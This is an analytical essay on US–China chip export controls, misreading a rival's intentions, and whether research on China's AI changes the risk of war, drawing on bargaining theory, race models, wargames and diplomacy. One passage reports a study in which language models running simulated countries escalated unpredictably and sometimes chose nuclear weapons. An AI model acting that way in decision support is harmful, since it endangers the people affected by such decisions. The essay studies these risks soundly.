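A growing market share for Chinese chips doesn't necessarily show that an export control sped up substitution. Suppose China buys 80 units of foreign chips and 20 of its own. If a control cuts foreign sales to 30 units and domestic output doesn't change, the domestic share rises from 20% to 40%. Evidence that the control sped up substitution would have to show that domestic output grew faster than it would have without the control.

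Controls on chips and on chipmaking tools may also have opposite effects. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia, while a ban on tools makes it harder for Huawei's suppliers to serve them. A senior American official told CSIS that, in the effort to remove American technology, "on a scale of one to ten, China was already an eleven" before October 2022. If that is right, the controls could hardly have increased the government's effort, but they could still have pushed private companies to buy Chinese. So far, there is stronger evidence that the controls reduced China's supply of computing power than that they sped up its chip industry. That could change if Chinese factories learn to make advanced chips in large numbers.

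### When the response becomes the evidence

The ZTE case also shows how one control can help justify the next. After the 2018 ban, China stockpiled chips and increased subsidies for domestic suppliers. In 2020 its leaders declared technological self-sufficiency a "strategic pillar" of national development. By CSIS's account, when the Biden administration took office, China was going to seek independence in chips whatever Washington did. Reassurance therefore seemed pointless, so the administration aimed to make China's strategy fail, and then imposed the October 2022 controls.

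CSIS's account draws on interviews with officials, and the administration also had secret intelligence, so this was probably not the administration's only reason. But part of the behaviour that made China look determined was a response to an earlier American decision. An analyst who treats that behaviour as independent evidence of China's aims will be too confident.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that China wants to dominate the chip industry or that it mainly wants to avoid being cut off. Before the ZTE ban, the chance that China would heavily subsidise chips it could buy more cheaply abroad might have been 60% if it wanted dominance and 10% if it mainly wanted to avoid being cut off. Seeing the subsidies would then move the odds to six to one in favour of dominance. After the ban, either aim would make such subsidies very likely, say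 90%, so seeing them should leave the odds even. An analyst who kept using the pre-ban percentages would still put the odds at six to one.

Evidence from before a control is therefore more useful for judging what China originally wanted. The 2014 chip fund predates both the ZTE ban and the 2015 ban on selling Intel's best processors to Chinese supercomputer centres. The import-replacement roadmap of September 2015 is less clear evidence because it came months after the Intel ban.

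Analysts can also look for behaviour that fear of a cut-off wouldn't explain. Building far more factories for older chips than China needs would be one example, although local governments competing for investment could produce the same surplus. Xi's call to make foreigners more dependent on China looks like another, but he presented that dependence as a way to deter foreign pressure.

Chinese analysts can make the same mistake about the United States if they treat the October 2022 export controls as proof of a fixed American plan to hold China back and overlook how much Washington was reacting to China's own drive for self-reliance.

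## Whether the research changes the risk of war between great powers

Nobody has measured whether research on China's AI makes war between the United States and China more or less likely. Accurate estimates could keep governments out of a war that each expects to win. They could also persuade a government to attack before its rival pulls ahead. The evidence comes from historical statistics, simulations, surveys and a few accounts of unofficial diplomacy, and almost all of it covers only some of the steps by which a report could affect the risk of war.

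### How better estimates could prevent a war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight when war harms both sides so much. Both would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the war would produce. An explanation of war between rational governments therefore has to show what stopped them from reaching a deal.

Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100 units, each would lose 10 units by fighting, whoever won, and both believe that country A would win 60% of the time. A expects 50 units from a war (60 − 10) and B expects 30 (40 − 10), so any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 units is better for both than fighting. But if A thinks it would win 80% of the time and B puts A's chance at 40%, no deal satisfies both, because A won't accept less than 70 units and B won't concede more than 50.

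Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Governments can't easily correct such mistakes by talking, because revealing war plans makes them less useful and a state that wants concessions has a reason to exaggerate its strength. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it wouldn't tolerate military action against Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and discounted the warning.

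Outside research, such as American tests of Chinese models, could help here because it doesn't depend on the rival's word. However, Fearon also showed that two governments can agree exactly on who is stronger and still go to war, because each may misjudge how much the other is willing to suffer. Powell (2006) describes the resulting trade-off, in which a state that offers its rival more makes war less likely but keeps less for itself. A government that doesn't know its rival's limits may rationally run some risk of war to get a better deal. Analysts can't learn from a benchmark what losses China's leaders would accept over Taiwan.

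### How research could raise the risk

In a security dilemma, a country that arms itself out of fear frightens its rival into arming too. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a report by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gives a Cold War example. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons, Soviet officials apparently suspected a trick. Ken Alibek, who worked in the Soviet programme and later defected, recalled that they saw defensive research at an American laboratory as a sign of a hidden weapons effort, although their spies had found no concrete proof. The Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history.

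Similar mistakes are easy to make with AI because the same systems have civilian and military uses. Founders Pledge points out that some techniques for making models safer also make them more useful, so a country could mistake a rival's safety programme for an attempt to get ahead. Analysts who exaggerate what the rival has built make the problem worse.

Fearon doesn't think a security dilemma explains war by itself, since frightened governments can still negotiate. The dilemma becomes dangerous when it leads to a misjudgement, or when a deal depends on a promise that nobody can trust.

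Such promises are why accurate information can cause a war. Suppose A and B are dividing 1,000 units, 100 this year and 900 over the following decades. The winner of a war would take everything for good, but each side would lose 100 units by fighting. A has a 60% chance of winning today, but B is about to pull ahead, which will reduce A's chance to 20%.

If A attacks now, it can expect 500 units (600 − 100). If A waits, B might give it all 100 units this year, but later B would concede at most 280 of the remaining 900, which is the 180 A could expect to win by fighting plus the 100 B would save by avoiding a war. A can therefore hope for at most 380 by waiting, so it attacks. B would promise A 550 units to prevent this, but A has no reason to think that a stronger B would keep its word. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

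If A's analysts had missed B's progress, A would have expected to keep about 60% of the total and would have seen no reason to fight, so the accurate report causes the war. A false report of the same shift would also have caused a war, while an accurate report that no shift was coming could calm a government that feared one. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, argues that commitment problems of this kind create a significant risk of war before one country develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

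### Learning that the race is close

Information can also change how carefully countries develop a weapon. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* mathematically models states that must trade safety against speed as they build a dangerous new military technology. When these states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they discover that they are far apart and more if they discover that they are close. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

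The choice of measure matters because China looks close behind on test scores but far behind on computing power, and in the model those two impressions would have opposite effects on government decisions.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leader and a laggard deciding whether to race to superintelligence or accept a pause. When both are sure that superintelligence is possible and don't weigh the harm of a catastrophe too heavily, the laggard becomes desperate and the leader self-confident. Moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational in more situations, because neither side knows whether anyone can win. A smaller prize for the winner also favors a pause. On this model, a study that convinced both governments that superintelligence was within reach could encourage them to race, even if the study was correct.

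Models like these depend on their designers' assumptions about governments, so it helps to watch how people behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. Unsafe choices brought faster progress but raised the player's own risk of disaster. Players took more risks when they fell behind. If officials react the same way, a report that puts their country behind could lead them to cut corners, while one that puts it ahead could make them more careful. But the players were individuals in a simple game, with no allies, advisers or voters. They also risked disaster only for themselves, whereas a government that mishandles a dangerous technology may harm people in other countries.

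### The triple risk of an AI race

In October 2026 Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argued in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that in a race to superintelligence, the United States could lose, provoke a war, or build something that nobody can control.

An AI race could lead to war in several ways. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might let AI decide when to launch. Because AI systems are hard to count, each side might overestimate its own strength, as Russia did before its war with Japan in 1904. Governments might also fear that a rival's AI would find their missile submarines or make a perfect missile defence, leaving them unable to retaliate. Because many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, an AI race would also make the island more important in a dispute that could already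 lead to war.

Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a government would attack to stop a rival's AI programme. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. But Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if the rival's AI were evidently improving itself very quickly. Officials' disbelief may therefore be reducing the risk of war, and a good intelligence report could end that disbelief. Disbelief also makes officials less likely to take precautions against losing control of AI.

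The paper responds to an argument for racing made by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He wrote in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time for safety work and let Washington negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China wouldn't attack first and that an American government would use its lead to work on safety.

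Fearon, writing for RAND in 2025, doubted that AI could overturn nuclear deterrence. He argued that a state could protect its nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, a country that falls behind in AI is in less danger than it might fear, and has less reason to attack. Showing this convincingly might reduce the risk of war more than refining estimates of how far China lags. Rendall and colleagues object that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make leaders too quick to attack.

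The paper argues from theory and history and presents no new data on how governments behave. It also warns that American talk of a race could push China into one. To test that, researchers would need evidence that Chinese leaders changed their plans because of such talk. The talk could have the same effect in Beijing whether it is sincere or a sales pitch, since Chinese analysts read both kinds.

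### Fear of China and safety rules at home

Fear of a rival can affect safety even if it never leads to war. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must drop safety rules to win the AI race. In 2025 the US House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China, but the ban didn't become law. That same year, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

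Abiri argues that giving up AI regulation to gain a lead makes sense only if the lead lasts, rules slow innovation a great deal, and the country is safer without them. He rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, he writes, so a country would give up lasting protection for a brief advantage. He also argues that clear rules attract investment and that deregulation makes cyberattacks and biological weapons more likely.

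His evidence on the lead is open to challenge. A small difference in public test scores can hide a larger one in ability, as the private tests of Chinese models suggest. Even a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI began to improve itself. Much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI. Fear of China also does not always count against regulation, since Anthropic has argued for both chip controls and safety rules.

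If Abiri is right that leads disappear within months, a government has less reason to attack a rival that is about to pull ahead, because it could expect to catch up. His argument about safety rules would then also count against preventive war.

### Arms races and wargames

Political scientists have tested whether arms races lead to war. In a 1979 study, Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that came during an arms race, 23 led to war (82%), compared with 3 of the other 71 (4%).

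Critics objected that Wallace counted many pairs of countries in the world wars as separate cases, so a few very large wars produced much of the result. Paul Diehl recounted the disputes under different rules in 1983 and found that only a quarter of those that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and that about three-quarters of the wars had no such build-up beforehand. Countries also arm when they expect a war, so arms races and wars would be correlated even if arming didn't make war more likely. These studies give some reason to worry about arms races, but they can't show how much research on a rival adds to one. Companies do most AI work, so competition in AI may not resemble a race to build battleships.

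Wargames can explore situations that have never happened. In 2020 Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND reported on a game about a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous weapons. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let five language models run eight imaginary countries. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model chose nuclear weapons.

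One game among experts is useful for finding problems, but not for estimating how often they would occur. The language models of 2024 are out of date, and people aren't obliged to follow a model's advice. Both studies were about putting AI into weapons or decisions, and neither tested whether players with a better estimate of their rival's AI were less likely to fight.

### What experts and the public believe

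*Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports a CSIS survey of 79 former US officials and China specialists. In December 2025, 41% thought the risk of a US–China conflict over Taiwan in the next three years was higher than it had been a year earlier, 24% thought it was lower, and 35% saw no change. With so few respondents, chance could move the larger figures by about ten percentage points. About 68% agreed that China now saw the United States as less committed to defending Taiwan. In Fearon's argument, this kind of belief about willingness to fight matters as much as military strength.

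None of the survey's 17 questions concerned AI, so the results can't show whether AI contributed to the experts' worries. In a different survey, by the Institute for Security and Technology, just over half of the respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation. That was an opinion about the technology, though, and research on AI could still lower the risk.

An older experiment tested messages about an AI arms race on the American public. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a 2019 report on public opinion, describes how all participants first read that leading analysts believed such a race was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random. In the first, a National Security Council official called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. In the second, Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The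 third quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on the same danger and on using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then gave their views on two policies: investing more in military AI even if that made the race worse, and cooperating with China even if the United States lost some advantages. On average people weakly supported both, and support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other (correlation −0.05). Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, while the other articles had little effect.

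Musk and Hawking warned of the same danger, so the difference between them may come from the speaker, the wording or chance. The official's call for investment didn't noticeably increase support for it. That is little evidence against the idea that talk of a race can help bring one about, because even the people who read no article had just been told that a race was beginning. The experiment therefore couldn't measure the effect of hearing that for the first time. It also took place years before ChatGPT, and the public doesn't decide how much to spend on military AI.

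### Unofficial dialogues

Unofficial dialogues, also called Track II diplomacy, are among the most direct attempts to reduce the risk of war with better information. Experts and former officials from rival countries meet and then brief their governments. Founders Pledge estimates that charities spend only $1–4 million a year on such programmes involving the United States. One session usually costs $100,000–300,000. Founders Pledge has helped fund several US–China dialogues, including one on AI run by Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing. In that dialogue, the two sides have worked on common definitions of terms such as "autonomy".

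The best example of a dialogue correcting a dangerous mistake comes from 2020, when parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former American policymaker told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials raised this fear in unofficial dialogues and that it then reached the Pentagon's leaders. General Mark Milley reportedly told his Chinese counterpart that there would be no surprise attack.

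This is close to what Fearon's theory would predict, because one side misread the other's intentions and communication helped to correct the mistake. But the account of the dialogues' role comes from one unnamed person, and American intelligence might have picked up the same fear without the dialogues. Nobody outside China knows what its military would have done if Milley hadn't called.

The case for the AI dialogues is weaker. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Founders Pledge says it funded US–China AI dialogues that "preceded" the agreement. The dialogues may have helped, but the order of events doesn't show that they did. Both governments also had their own reasons to keep control of their weapons.

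The statistical evidence is thin too. Founders Pledge cites a study by Tobias Böhmelt, which suggests that official mediation of conflicts is about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial talks support it. The charity regards this as weak evidence, because conflicts where unofficial talks are possible may be easier to settle anyway. A reader commenting on *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study of Cold War talks among scientists, adds that dialogues are too rare to study in large numbers and that researchers can't run randomised trials of them.

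Dialogues can also do harm. Some participants may be there to collect intelligence or spread false claims, and a delegation that exaggerated its country's AI capabilities could speed up a race. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint safety work could improve a rival's AI or expose secrets. For example, two countries that jointly studied how AI might attack power grids or other digital infrastructure might have to reveal their weak points to each other.

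### What the numerical estimates rest on

*Great power conflict report*, from the funder Founders Pledge, estimates about a one-in-three chance of a war at least as large as the Second World War in the next 100 years. The researchers combined three models, weighted by their own judgement: the historical rate of about two major wars a century, a statistical model in which most wars are small and a few are enormous, and a model in which the risk fell after 1945. *Great power conflict*, from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, also estimates a one-in-three chance, but for any war between great powers before 2050.

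Converting both to an annual risk shows how different they are:

annual risk = 1 − (1 − total risk)^(1 ÷ number of years)

A one-in-three chance of war over 100 years is about 0.4% a year, while the same chance over 30 years is about 1.3%. The estimates differ partly because 80,000 Hours includes smaller wars. They also aren't independent, since Stephen Clare worked on both.

To estimate what research does to the risk, a funder would need several more numbers.

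| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Past rate of great-power wars | Historical records |
| Change in the rate since 1945 | Judgement, with some statistical support |
| Chance that a report changes a decision | Guesswork guided by a few cases |
| Effect of the decision on the risk of war | Guesswork, including whether it raises or lowers the risk |

No one appears to have published an estimate of the last two for research on China's AI. Founders Pledge warns that projects in this field often have large risks as well as large benefits.

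Funders may still support the work because a war between great powers could kill so many people. The Second World War killed about 66 million. If a $200,000 dialogue reduced the chance of another war that size by one in a million, it would save 66 lives on average, or one for about every $3,000. An average of 66 more people would die if it raised the chance by the same amount. No one can measure a change that small, so the case for the grant depends almost entirely on the reasons for expecting the dialogue to reduce the risk.

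### A report with an unknown effect

Suppose a report has a 5% chance of changing a decision on chip exports, and that change could alter the annual risk of war by between −0.1 and +0.1 percentage points. The report's expected effect is then between −0.005 and +0.005 percentage points a year, or at most 1 in 20,000 in either direction. If every value in that range is equally likely, the average effect is zero.

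A tighter chip control might lower the risk of war by keeping China's military weaker and less confident of winning. It might also raise the risk by convincing China's leaders that time is against them, or by leaving them with less to lose if a war destroyed Taiwan's chip factories. An analyst who thinks the control is somewhat more likely to lower the risk might put the average effect of the decision at −0.01 percentage points a year. The report's expected effect would be 5% of that, a reduction of one chance in 200,000 a year, and a small change of opinion about China's likely reaction would turn the reduction into an increase.

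Even the largest effect in this example would be impossible to see in the historical record. An annual risk of 0.5% would produce about 100 wars in 20,000 years, give or take 20, and a risk of 0.4% would produce about 80. Distinguishing the two would therefore take roughly 20,000 years, if nothing else changed.

The absence of a great-power war since 1945 is also weak evidence about the annual risk. 80,000 Hours notes that even if the risk were 2% a year, there would be about a 20% chance of going 80 years without such a war. At 0.4% a year, the chance would be about 73%, so this record favours the lower figure by less than four to one.

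Researchers also can't compare the relationship between the United States and China with a similar one in which nobody studied Chinese AI, because none exists. Both governments keep secret many of the assessments and near misses that would help explain why a crisis ended peacefully.

### Outcomes that researchers could measure

Researchers can measure some of the steps by which a report might affect the risk of war, and funders already consider some of them. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* partly justifies a grant to CNAS by citing the think tank's ability to bring important people to a workshop. Attendance is easy to count, but it is weak evidence that anyone learned something true.

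A better test of a dialogue would be to ask each delegation, before and after, to predict how the other would answer a set of questions. The Americans might predict what share of the Chinese participants think the United States would attack first in a crisis over Taiwan, and the Chinese participants would answer that question anonymously. If the predictions became more accurate, the dialogue would have reduced the kind of misunderstanding that Fearon described. Governments could also record how often and how quickly the other side answered a crisis hotline.

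Wargames could test the effect of research more directly. Teams would play the same Taiwan crisis, and the organisers would randomly give half of them an accurate estimate of China's military AI and half an exaggerated one. The organisers could tell other teams, truthfully within the game, that China would overtake the United States in two years, to test whether expecting to fall behind makes people more willing to strike. If 30% of the teams with the accurate estimate attacked and 50% of those with the exaggerated one did, the organisers would need about 90 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With four people to a team, those two groups alone would require more than 700 players. People may also be more willing to start a war in a game than in real life.
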